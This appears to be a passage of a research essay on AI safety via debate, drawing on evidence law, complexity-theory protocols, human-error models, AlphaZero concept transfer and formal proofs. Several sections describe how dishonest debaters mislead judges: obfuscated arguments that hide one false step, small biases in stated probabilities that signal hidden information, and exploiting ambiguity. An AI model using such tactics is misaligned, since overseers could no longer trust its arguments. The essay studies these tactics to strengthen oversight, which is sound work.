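Jurors also have to choose between opposing cases, and they often hear from experts whose evidence they cannot assess. According to Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, two American scholars of evidence law, jurors choose mainly by comparing explanations. *Juridical Proof and the Best Explanation* (Pardo and Allen, 2007) begins with an example from everyday reasoning. If today's newspapers report that the Cubs won yesterday, the best explanation for the reports is that the Cubs won, so we believe it.

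Their theory of legal proof, relative plausibility, applies this reasoning to trials. Jurors consider each side's explanation of the evidence as a whole, asking whether it is coherent and simple, how much of the evidence it covers, and whether it fits what they already know about the world. In an ordinary civil case, the claimant should win if the claimant's explanation is more plausible than the defendant's.

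The main alternative is to treat the standard of proof as a probability, so a claimant must show that the claim is more than 50 per cent likely. This leads to the conjunction problem, one of the difficulties Pardo and Allen (2018) discuss in *Relative Plausibility and its Critics*. The burden of proof applies to each element of a claim separately. Suppose a claimant has to prove that a driver was careless and that the carelessness caused an injury. If each element is 60 per cent likely and they are independent, the claimant has proved both, yet there is only a 36 per cent chance that both are true. Jurors who compare whole explanations do not combine separate findings in this way.

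A similar problem can arise in Shah's version of debate. Suppose an answer depends on ten independent claims, each 95 per cent likely to be true. The judge may hear an attack on one of them, find the claim very plausible and award the win to its defender. But the chance that all ten claims are true is only about 60 per cent. An opponent who knows which claim is false will attack it, which removes the problem. But if the debaters are also uncertain, the opponent may leave a false claim unchallenged.

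A judge who compares whole explanations can also find for the side that is probably wrong. Suppose the claimant's account of the accident has a 36 per cent chance of being true and the defendant's has a 20 per cent chance. The remaining 44 per cent belongs to accounts that neither side has offered, and in all of them the driver is not to blame. If plausibility follows probability, the claimant's explanation is the more plausible of the two, but there is a 64 per cent chance that the driver is not liable. An experimenter can avoid this problem in a debate by making sure that one of the two answers is correct. Nobody can guarantee that when the question is open, so both debaters might be defending wrong answers.

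Schachtman Law's *The Relative Implausibility of Relative Plausibility* (2025) criticises relative plausibility but acknowledges that it has a fair amount of support among American legal academics. Simon (2019), in *Thin empirics*, tends to agree that it is the best account of legal proof but complains that Allen and Pardo make an empirical claim without presenting data or testable hypotheses. Nance (2019), in *The limitations of relative plausibility theory*, considers it an important but incomplete description of how people draw inferences from evidence, and finds its defects more serious when Allen and Pardo use it to explain burdens of proof. These criticisms limit what the theory can contribute to the case for debate. Even if jurors do compare explanations, that does not show that the explanation they prefer is usually true.

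Ho (2019), in *How plausible is the relative plausibility theory of proof?*, mainly questions whether legal proof is comparative. One reason for doubt is that a defendant may offer no explanation and argue only that the claimant's evidence is too weak. A juror who agrees has found a fault in the claimant's case without preferring an alternative explanation. Allen and Pardo, in *Clarifying relative plausibility*, answered twenty published commentaries and added detail to address the complaint that their theory was ambiguous.

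The comparison has to be more demanding in a criminal trial, where the prosecution's explanation must be so much better than the alternatives that none of them leaves a reasonable doubt. Suppose the police find a stolen laptop in a man's bag. The prosecution says he took it from an office, and he says he bought it from someone in a pub. A civil court might find the first explanation somewhat more plausible and order him to pay the owner. A criminal jury with the same opinion should acquit him if his explanation remained a reasonable possibility.

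People who use debate can make the same choice between standards. A training game can reward whichever debater had the better case, much as a civil court would. A developer deciding whether an AI system is safe enough to release might want something closer to the criminal standard, and refuse if there were still any plausible case that the system was dangerous. The developer would then sometimes reject a safe system because the honest debater could not remove every doubt.

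Courts also keep jurors from hearing some arguments that might sway them. *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law*, a forum post, cites rules that limit lawyers' use of witnesses' criminal convictions or religious beliefs to discredit them. Lawyers developed these rules through long experience with arguments that mislead people. The post suggests that developers could train AI debaters not to make similar arguments, or have a mediator remove them before the judge sees the debate.

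Shah would not judge debate by how well human institutions perform, partly because of the limits on time and explanation that he mentioned to bhauth. His purpose is also narrower than that of public debate. He told Hobbhahn that he wanted debate to ensure that an AI system does what its developers want. He thought that making sure AI systems say only true things would require a cultural change in what society wants from them. But developers already have an interest in knowing whether their own system is deceiving them.

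These are fair reasons not to dismiss debate just because juries and television audiences make mistakes. But Shah's point about time does not apply to the short debates that researchers usually run, since a trial can last weeks.

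## The view that a judge should check one small step

Under Shah's standard, the judge still has to decide whether an attack succeeded, and some theorists want to make that decision as small as possible. The debaters narrow their disagreement to one step, the judge checks it, and the rules determine the verdict from the result. The judge doesn't need to form an overall impression of the two cases. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes debate protocols as rules that constrain the debaters and specify how the judge should evaluate their arguments.

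### What a weak judge can decide

The idea comes from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. In the 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program that must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. They gave the debaters unlimited computing power.

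Such a judge can solve fairly easy problems alone. If an AI system proposes a solution, the judge can also settle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as a very large sudoku. If a second AI system can reply, the judge can settle whether some move works against every possible reply, and each extra turn adds another layer of moves and replies. Irving and colleagues showed that when the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, and both sides play optimally, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. One example is which player should win a game of Go with a turn limit.

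Their example of counting prime numbers shows how the judge manages this. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are below 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion). The judge can test whether one number is prime but cannot test a trillion. Alice also has to say how many primes lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 40 splits only one number is left, and the judge, who until then has only added and subtracted, tests whether it is prime. If Alice's total was right, she can give true figures at every split, so Bob never has a false one to attack.

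Irving and colleagues called these results analogies and did not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. The prime-counting debate also requires an honest Alice to know the true total. With the best method they cite, the number of steps is close to the square root of the range, so she would need about 10³⁰ steps for numbers up to 60 digits long. If she couldn't do this, she would have to guess, and Bob could defeat her.

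### Limiting the honest debater's work

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents protocols in which the honest debater can win with less computation. If an AI system needs *T* steps to solve a problem without having to convince anyone, the honest debater needs a number of steps proportional to *T* log *T*, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. For a problem of a million steps, that is about 20 million steps multiplied by some constant. The number of human judgments does not grow with *T*.

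The protocol's motivating example is a contract drafted by a language model. Misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost governments and companies millions of dollars, so someone has to be sure of every passage. But lawyers cannot read an entire contract closely every time a developer needs one piece of training feedback. In the protocol, the debaters predict what a person would say about each step of the work, and the judge asks real people only about the step in dispute, so people would see a small, fixed number of sentences however long the contract was.

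A fixed number of human answers can still be very large. People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so one of the protocols has Alice state a probability for each step. If Bob disputes a probability, the judge estimates it by collecting many human answers. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) restate this protocol with its constants in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. With these constants, the judge needs about 20 million independent answers to settle one dispute, even if small errors in the judgments change the final probability by no more than their own size. The constants come from a proof, and a tighter analysis might greatly reduce them.

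Brown-Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that the debaters must write out their reasoning in a form that people could check, given enough time and care. The protocols therefore do not help with concepts when the reasoning about them cannot be written out this way. They use two competing AI systems because standard theorems about checking a single untrusted system fail when the computation depends on human judgments that nobody can write as a program. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) nonetheless develops efficient protocols for such computations with only one AI system.

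### One gate in a million

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to decide the debate correctly. The paper represents the problem as a circuit, a network of gates that each take two bits and produce one. An AND gate produces 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate produces 1 if at least one input is 1.

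Suppose a fire alarm should ring if there is both smoke and heat, or if someone presses a button. An AND gate combines smoke and heat, and an OR gate combines the result with the button. There is smoke and heat, and nobody has pressed the button, so the alarm should ring. Alice claims it should not. She must write down a value for every gate, and Bob may then point to one gate.

Alice must write 0 for the OR gate, because 1 would concede that the alarm should ring. She then loses whatever she writes for the AND gate. If she writes 0, Bob points to that gate, and the judge sees that both its inputs are 1. If she writes 1, Bob points to the OR gate, which now has an input of 1 and a claimed output of 0.

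The same argument works for a circuit of any size. If every gate's value followed from its inputs, the circuit's output would be correct. So if Alice claims a false output, at least one gate's value does not follow from its inputs, and Bob can point to that gate. If her output is true, she can write the true value for every gate, and Bob will find no error to point to.

The judge first reads which gate Bob chose. Naming one gate out of *s* takes log₂(*s*) bits. The judge then reads three more bits, which are Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs. The total is at most

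log₂(*s*) + 3.

For a circuit of a million gates, log₂(*s*) is about 20, so the judge inspects about 23 bits. Doubling the number of gates adds one bit.

The debaters do much more work than the judge, since Alice writes a million values and Bob has to search them for an error. They could instead take turns choosing a path from the output down to one input, much as the holiday debate followed one path through its tree. The judge would then read one more bit than the circuit has levels, which is only a few bits for a shallow circuit but 1,001 for a circuit with 1,000 levels.

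Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the method to whole debates by having Alice write out the computation the judge would have performed on the transcript, while Bob points to an alleged error in it. They show that any problem that debate can decide efficiently needs only a number of queries proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million bits, they give a figure of about 20, however complex the problem. But by their own results, 20 is the minimum for a problem that depends on every bit of its input. If the judge's computation needed a number of gates equal to the cube of the input's length, their formula would give 63 queries.

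The theorem assumes that the debaters are all-powerful, so Bob always finds the bad gate. Prover-estimator debate, a 2025 protocol, addresses cases in which the debaters cannot find the flaw. The theorem also assumes that everyone knows the circuit, so the debaters cannot argue about what the question means or which steps would answer it. Finally, it assumes that the judge never makes a mistake when checking the gate. If the judge misread it 5 per cent of the time, the honest debater could lose 5 per cent of debates, because the verdict depends on nothing else. A majority vote among three judges with independent errors would reduce this to about 0.7 per cent, but it would not help if all three misunderstood what an OR gate does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models need as few queries as the theory predicts.

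### What the judge should do with the result

Once the judge has checked a step, an instruction has to connect the result to the verdict. Consider a judge who can add two numbers but no more, and a dispute about the sum of

14, 9, 6, 20, 31, 8, 12 and 5.

Alice correctly says 105, and Bob says 108. Bob says the first four numbers add up to 49 and the last four to 59. The judge can confirm that 49 + 59 = 108. Alice disputes the 59, so Bob splits it into 42 for the first pair and 17 for the second. Alice disputes the 42. The judge adds 31 and 8 and gets 39.

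If the judge is told to rule by the outcome of the disputed step, Alice wins. A judge told instead to rule for the side that seems most likely to be right has much less to go on. Bob was wrong about one pair, but Alice's total could also be wrong, because the judge has not added the other pairs. A judge who trusted neither debater would have only the one confirmed sum to rely on.

Under the "most likely" instruction, Bob also has little reason to split his total. Suppose the judge knows that the debater who answers first is usually right, because that debater had first choice of answer. If Bob goes first, he can say 108, refuse to explain, and call Alice's figures false. The judge cannot add eight numbers and may side with Bob because he answered first. Splitting the total would only have given Alice something to attack. The rules therefore have to make a debater either support any claim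 the opponent disputes or forfeit the claim.

*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* describes OpenAI experiments that used a rule of this kind. When the debaters disagreed about a statement, they began a shorter debate about that statement alone, and its result decided the original debate. A simpler rule, under which any statement stands unless someone answers it, would give an advantage to whoever spoke last.

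Ruling by the disputed step is risky because the judge treats unchallenged claims as true. Early in training, Alice may not be good enough to pick out the false one. Bob could split 108 into 52 and 56, and Alice might attack the 56, which is correct, instead of the 52, which is false. Bob would then defend the 56 and win the debate with a false total, even though the judge added correctly and followed the instruction.

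### When the person checking makes mistakes

People also misread figures and get tired. Zhang and colleagues point out that doubly-efficient debate and similar protocols with one AI system treat human judgments as correct by definition. In their own model, the person checking a language model's claim can make mistakes.

The running example is a conference schedule that supposedly has no conflicts. The organiser writes a complete list of requirements, draws one at random, and checks the schedule against it using the records. Suppose a speaker called Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel that starts at 10:15. If the organiser draws the requirement that these sessions do not overlap, the schedule fails, regardless of the language model's output. If the schedule violates at least one of the *J* requirements on the list, a random draw finds a violation with probability at least 1/*J*.

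Let *q* be an upper limit on the probability that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and let *c* be a lower limit on the probability that they do carry it out correctly. A false claim then passes one check with probability at most

1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The person rejects the claim at the first failed check. After each passed check, the person multiplies these limits together and accepts the claim once the product falls to a level chosen in advance, such as 5 per cent. Zhang and colleagues prove that the person then has at most a 5 per cent chance of accepting a false claim, however the language model adapts its answers.

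A true claim can also fail at each additional check, because the language model may reply inadequately or the person may misread a good reply. If the model replies adequately with probability at least *a* in each round, the chance that a true claim survives *n* checks is at least (*ac*)ⁿ.

Zhang and colleagues work through an example in which a language model claims to have multiplied two 20-by-20 matrices (square tables of numbers). A person can test the product by multiplying both sides of the equation by a random column of zeros and ones. A wrong product passes this test at most half the time. Zhang and colleagues want to accept a wrong product no more than 5 per cent of the time and a correct one at least 90 per cent of the time. With the error rates they assume, the chance of accepting a wrong product could still be as high as 6.5 per cent after four checks. After five, it is at most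 3.3 per cent, and a correct product has at least a 91 per cent chance of acceptance. Six checks would lower that guarantee to less than 90 per cent, so five is the only number that meets both targets.

Zhang and colleagues compare this with a person who does the whole multiplication once. A perfect calculation would expose any error, but they assume that people make more mistakes on longer tasks, which leaves a 6.2 per cent chance of accepting a wrong product. If they halve the assumed difficulty of the long calculation, that chance falls to 3.4 per cent and doing the whole multiplication once is good enough. The advantage of small steps therefore depends on how error-prone people are at each task, and they have not tested their model on people.

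Random checks are much less useful when they are unlikely to land on the error. If a schedule has 100 requirements and the organiser checks correctly 90 per cent of the time, the schedule would have to pass 332 checks in a row to reach the 5 per cent limit. The guaranteed chance that a correct schedule passes them all is far below one in a trillion. If an opponent could reliably find Lee's conflict, the same organiser could check only the requirement the opponent pointed to, and the chance of either kind of wrong verdict would be at most 10 per cent.

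Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one language model questioned another, without prescribed checks. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers unchanged and 15 per cent of its wrong ones. On harder questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25 per cent of the correct answers and 32 per cent of the wrong ones. They suggest that the questioner may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only the parts it partly understood. If so, choosing which step to check may take more understanding than checking it, which is a reason to leave that choice to a capable opponent.

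Saunders and colleagues at Ought, a research organisation, tested whether people can evaluate an argument one step at a time (2020). They wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews, and showed each participant a single step without the review or the other steps. Evaluations of the main claim alone separated true claims from false ones no better than chance. Evaluations that included one or two levels of supporting claims did better, because participants found implausible steps in some arguments for false claims. However, Zhang and colleagues note that judgments of individual steps varied widely and that the combined verdict was unreliable. Ought described its analysis as exploratory.

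Such variation matters a great deal if one objection is enough to reject an argument, because every step is another chance for someone to object wrongly. In a debate, the judge rules on only one step, but the other steps cannot make up for a mistake there.

Experts may also disagree about a small step. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment on one AI model is to whether another model is scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. This decision is only one part of a larger safety assessment. Dividing the assessment into parts still helps if people judge each part more accurately than the whole, but the paper leaves open how far this is true of alignment research.

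### Correct verdicts and steered evidence

A judge can check the right step and give the correct verdict, yet still have a slanted view of the evidence. Holland and colleagues describe a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The honest debater can prove that it is, while choosing evidence that suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. Each piece of evidence may be accurate, but the judge isn't asked to decide what caused the damage. If the city later used the transcript to decide who should pay for repairs, it would rely on evidence that the opponent had no reason to contest on that point.

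Holland and colleagues prove a related result for the protocol in which Alice states a probability for each step. Bob cannot win by disputing a figure that is only slightly wrong, so Alice can move every figure up a little to signal one answer to some hidden question, or down a little to signal the other. If the changes are small enough, her chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of what the underlying computation would give. The information the transcript contains about the hidden question grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds, up to a limit. This measures what someone could learn from the transcript, so it does not show that a human judge would notice the signal or be misled by it.

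A partial remedy is to let Bob challenge a steady bias across many rounds as well as a single inaccurate figure. With a window of 100 rounds, he can expose a bias one-tenth as large as he could with a window of one round. The judge then has to audit the whole window, which gives up some of the work saved by checking a single step.

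## Whether every concept can be reduced to steps a person can check

Having a judge check a single step works only if the argument can be broken into steps that a person can check. Shah expects such an argument to exist for almost anything an AI system could know, even if it is far too long for anyone to read. Hobbhahn is less sure, and the doubt is strongest for knowledge that a system learned from examples rather than worked out by reasoning.

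### The universality threshold

The idea of a universality threshold, above which a reasoner could eventually grasp any concept, comes from writing on iterated amplification, a training method that Paul Christiano proposed. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives each to a copy of an AI assistant, and combines the answers. Developers then train a new assistant to give the combined answer directly, and the person uses copies of it on harder questions. This process has no obvious limit if people can always find a useful way to split a question, but adding assistants will not help with questions that nobody can split.

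Computers are a partial analogy. Given enough time and memory, a very simple computer can run any program a supercomputer can, but a machine that can only add cannot. Those who place people above the threshold think human reasoning is like the simple computer, slow but with no limit on what it can eventually work out.

Christiano later tried to make the idea more precise with what he called ascription universality. Roughly, an overseer, such as a person with many AI assistants, has this property if it knows everything we could reasonably say a simpler system knows. *Debate update* refers readers to this work for a definition of "what the model knows".

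Hobbhahn asked Shah why it would matter that people could eventually understand a concept if it took them a billion years, or until the heat death of the universe. Shah answered that an exponentially large argument tree leading to the right answer would then probably exist, and a debate could plausibly reach the same answer by following one path through it. He did not believe that a person who studied exactly how the AI system had arrived at the concept, and worked out what each step added, would still not understand it after a billion years.

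A short debate could replace a very long period of thinking. Suppose a scholar studies a concept for a billion years, or about 9 trillion hours, and keeps notes. Alice says what the notes conclude, and she and Bob then repeatedly halve the part of the notes in dispute, as in the debate about counting primes. After 43 halvings, only about an hour of the scholar's work remains, and the judge checks whether that hour's notes follow from the earlier ones.

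Notes from the nine-hundred-millionth year would use ideas that the scholar had spent millions of years developing, so the judge could not understand them. Alice would have to explain those ideas in terms the judge already knew. Bob could dispute part of her explanation, and the debate would move to that part. The debate would reach a step the judge can check only if the scholar could put their understanding into words that someone without the same education can check.

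Shah's answer to Hobbhahn's question about teaching a dog quantum physics raises the same difficulty. He thought that in a billion years you might teach a dog to communicate, use language, combine concepts and apply logic, and could then explain quantum physics to it as you would to a person. But he agreed that debate with dogs as judges would fail, because dogs' current abilities are below the threshold. So it is not enough that a judge could eventually understand something after training that greatly changed their abilities. A debate needs steps that the judge can check with the abilities they have now.

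People have language and logic, which is a good reason to think they are above the threshold but does not prove it. Shah conceded that debate would not work if AI systems knew things that people could not comprehend in any amount of time. Neither he nor Hobbhahn proposed a way to find out whether this is the case. A person might have trouble telling an idea they could never understand from one that needed another year of study.

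Even if the tree exists, the debaters have to find their way through it. In *Debate update*, Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano write that they had hoped debate could support any true answer with an argument, possibly exponentially long, whose individual steps people could understand. The mathematical results behind this hope assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano came to think the hope was too optimistic, partly because of obfuscated arguments. If the honest debater's computing power is limited, they write, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that can be verified with that much computing power.

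### Knowledge that comes from examples

Barnes and Christiano hypothesised that there are broadly two ways to know something. One is step-by-step reasoning, as in logic or calculation. The other is generalising from data, as when someone recognises a pattern after seeing many cases. Debate mainly checks the first kind.

A doctor who has seen thousands of rashes may be right to be 90 per cent sure that a new one is harmless, yet be unable to write an argument for it that a layperson could check line by line. Barnes and Christiano think that experts are justified in 90 per cent confidence far more often than they can write such an argument in a reasonable time. Experts have concepts that make their reasoning much shorter, and they may trust those concepts from experience rather than because they derived them from simpler principles.

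The doctor could still give the judge an argument based on the rash's colour, its edges and how fast it spread. But these might not be the reasons the doctor believes the rash is harmless, and the doctor might be much worse at finding mistakes in the argument than at recognising rashes. An honest AI debater could have the same problem. It would have to turn a reliable intuition into a long argument it had never needed before, while its opponent looked for weak points.

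A judge could rely on the doctor's track record instead, as Goldman's novice would. But the debaters might then argue about whether the new rash resembles the old ones, and the answer could depend on concepts the judge lacks.

Barnes and Christiano considered two ways forward. Researchers could identify a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find flaws, or they could find reasons to trust what a model learns from its training data without checking each conclusion by debate. Barnes and Christiano had been thinking about the second approach, and suggested that machine-learning experiments or theory would be better for studying it than experiments on people.

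### Teaching a machine's concepts to grandmasters

People can also learn a concept from examples, without an explicit argument for it. Researchers have tried this with AlphaZero, a chess program that became stronger than any human player by playing against itself. Some of what it learned was already familiar to human players. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the internal representations of the program, although it was trained without human games.

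Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players lacked. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with worse lines that it had considered. For each candidate concept they searched for a list of numbers *v*, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

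*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every point *t* in the line.

Here *z*⁺ₜ is the program's internal activity at that point in the preferred line, and *z*⁻ₜ is its activity at the same point in a worse one. If *v* meets this condition, it represents something that is at least as strong at every point in the preferred line as at the same point in the worse one. For concepts that help a player avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

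Schut and colleagues then checked whether an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn each concept. They trained it on positions that illustrated the concept and tested it on new ones. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They also compared AlphaZero's games with human games and dropped 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts as not new enough, which left fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates.

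Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human test. Each tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

All four improved. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 (47 per cent) afterwards. The largest individual gain was from none of 12 to five of 12, and the smallest was from six of 16 to seven of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts tested, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

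In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The advanced pawn left Black's king exposed, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without that pawn move, White would have been losing.

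These results offer some support for the idea that people can learn what machines know, but the sample was very small. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. They note that the second set of puzzles may have differed in difficulty, and that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. They compared concept training with training on random positions when they taught the weaker program, but not when they taught the grandmasters. They also selected the concepts partly because a machine could learn them, so the study shows little about the candidates they discarded.

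The study's implications for debate are less clear. The grandmasters learned from examples, and Schut and colleagues warned that their own verbal descriptions might not fully capture the concepts. A debater could also show a judge examples, but most judges would know the subject less well than a world champion knows chess. The grandmasters also had no reason to distrust AlphaZero. They learned to choose the moves it would choose, and would have learned bad moves if it had been trying to mislead them.

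### Stronger debaters and the same judge

If debaters could always reduce a dispute to a step anyone can check, a weak judge should do nearly as well as a strong one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) collected some evidence on this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, using AI models as both debaters and judges. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means winning about 91 per cent of the time. They also rated each model separately on how well it judged debates and how well it misled judges.

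Each debate lasted three rounds, and the questions came from four collections, 20 from each. On questions about common misconceptions, models with more general ability were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. Two other collections gave similar results. On the fourth, a set of yes-or-no questions, general ability made little difference to either role.

Engels and colleagues consider this promising, because an AI system that specialises in oversight might remain effective against very persuasive debaters. But the results suggest that able debaters did not make up for a weak judge by explaining things better. The experiment was not a good test of whether they could, because three rounds left little time to narrow a dispute to one step, and most of the questions did not depend on concepts that were new to the judge.

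They also estimated how well oversight would work as a chain, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Every step has to succeed, so two steps with a 72 per cent chance each would both succeed only about 52 per cent of the time. With a 400-point gap between the first overseer and the final system, the estimated success rate was 51.7 per cent for debate and between 9.4 and 13.5 per cent for their three other oversight games.

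Debate's large lead over the other games is misleading, because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while a player acting at random in the other games almost never wins. The estimate is also an extrapolation, since the models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377. It is therefore weak evidence about a person judging a far more capable system, but it gives no reason to expect that the size of the capability gap won't matter.

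### Machine-checked proofs and the meaning of the question

Mathematicians have gone furthest in reducing arguments to checkable steps. They can write a theorem and its proof in the programming language Lean, and software then checks that every step follows. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes why Tom Hales wanted software to check his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the most efficient way to pack spheres. The proof took hundreds of pages and extensive computer calculations, and after years of work, the referees at a leading journal could not certify all of it.

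With Lean, nobody has to understand a proof to know that its steps are valid. In September 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, said it had been very difficult to get any human understanding out of it.

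A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. Suppose you ask for a proof that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous unsolved problem. Someone has mistakenly defined "prime" in Lean to include every odd number. The proof is now trivial, because any even number *n* equals 1 + (*n* − 1), and both terms are odd. Lean will accept the proof, and every step will be valid, but you will not have an answer to your question.

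Checking the statement can take much less work than checking the proof. OpenAI had published ten other results in August 2026, and its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that OpenAI staff helped write the proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness. The accompanying document is 249 pages long, but noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a technology company's blog post, notes that checking the translation requires reading only twelve formal statements. The reader must still know the mathematics well enough to notice a wrong definition.

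A valid formal proof may also differ from the written argument it accompanies. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its formal proof in Lean and found that the two did not correspond. Hansen still thought the Lean code contained a solution, and OpenAI said its models might have produced two distinct proofs. Lean could check that the code was valid, but people had to compare the code with the paper.

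Most of the AI-generated mathematics that OpenAI released next had no formal proof. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, and about 42 per cent of the main results had a version in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated a central argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. A sign is among the easiest things in a proof to check, but a person has to look at the right step to find the error.

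The number of manuscripts made that difficult. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts related to his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a formal proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes another mathematician, Andrew Sutherland, who expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

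Debate could help with both tasks. An opponent could point to the sign error, or to a consequence of a bad definition. In the primes example, the opponent would only need to say, "By this definition, 9 is prime." A judge who knows that 9 is 3 × 3, and that a prime has no such factors, can see the mistake without reading the proof. A judge who does not know what a prime is would have to learn that before deciding whether the proof answers the question.

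Most questions developers want to ask have no agreed formal statement. A developer who wants to know whether an AI system is safe to release could ask for a proof that it never sends data outside the company's network. Even if the proof were perfect, the system might still put faulty code into a product the company sells. An opponent could point this out, but the developer would need to know what they had meant by "safe" to see why it mattered.

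## When every step looks plausible and the conclusion is false

In the primes example, the opponent could point to the bad definition. But sometimes both debaters know that an argument is wrong and neither can find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano encountered such arguments in 2020 while testing debate with people, and called them obfuscated. They are a serious problem for Shah's standard, under which a judge can trust a claim that an equally capable opponent has failed to refute.

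### How debaters built arguments that nobody could refute

In the experiments behind *Debate update*, people argued about physics problems in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters kept finding ways to mislead the judge, so the researchers repeatedly changed the rules to stop them. Some debaters were evasive and steered the discussion away from their weakest points, so the researchers made each side state definite claims and then continued the debate on one of them.

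Other dishonest debaters made an ambiguous statement early on and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The remedy was cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a copy of the debater from earlier in the debate. A dishonest debater then has to settle every meaning in advance or risk being contradicted by its copy. Human debaters can't be copied, so the researchers proposed questioning a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

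None of these rules stopped obfuscated arguments. The dishonest debater gave a long argument of clear, consistent claims. At least one was false, but the debater did not know which. Cross-examining a copy of the debater can expose a changed story, but the copy cannot identify the false claim if the debater never knew which one it was.

Barnes and Christiano describe how to build an argument whose steps all look plausible but whose conclusion is false. Suppose Alice must defend a false claim *F*. She picks a statement *P* that is as likely to be true as false, and argues that *P* is true and that *P* implies *F*. The first step is false if *P* is false, and the second is false if *P* is true, so exactly one of them is false. She then supports each step in the same way with another fifty-fifty statement. After seven rounds she has 128 steps, one of them false. To trace the flaw, Bob would have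 to know whether the statement she used at each of the seven levels was true.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, the number in Shah's example. A quick test shows that it has prime factors, although nobody has publicly found them. The dishonest debater says it has none and splits this into two claims: no prime factor is smaller than some number *X*, and none is larger. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false. But anyone who could reliably identify a false claim could also factor the number, so the honest debater can say only that there is a mistake somewhere.

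The honest debater can also explain why the test works. The dishonest debater can then reply, in the same words, that some step in this explanation must be wrong but they cannot say which. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this particular trick to succeed, because the honest debater could probably persuade the judge that a mistake in the explanation would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048.

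They found the physics arguments harder to tell apart. For every physics question they studied, as far as they could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument that looked like an honest one. The honest arguments were long too, and two already had about 30 steps each with less than half of the tree written out. A judge would often have needed to be at least 99 per cent sure about a single step to side with the honest debater.

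The researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The tactic's value was also less clear in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater has many other ways to cause confusion.

### A hundred steps and one mistake

Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps and needs all of them. Exactly one is false, and nobody has any idea which. Everyone should then be 99 per cent confident in each step, yet the argument gives its conclusion no support.

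A judge can infer very little about the whole argument from the figure of 99 per cent. If each step had an independent 1 per cent chance of being false, the chance that all 100 were true would be about 37 per cent. If the steps were all true or all false together, that chance would be 99 per cent. Here it is zero, because one step is certainly false.

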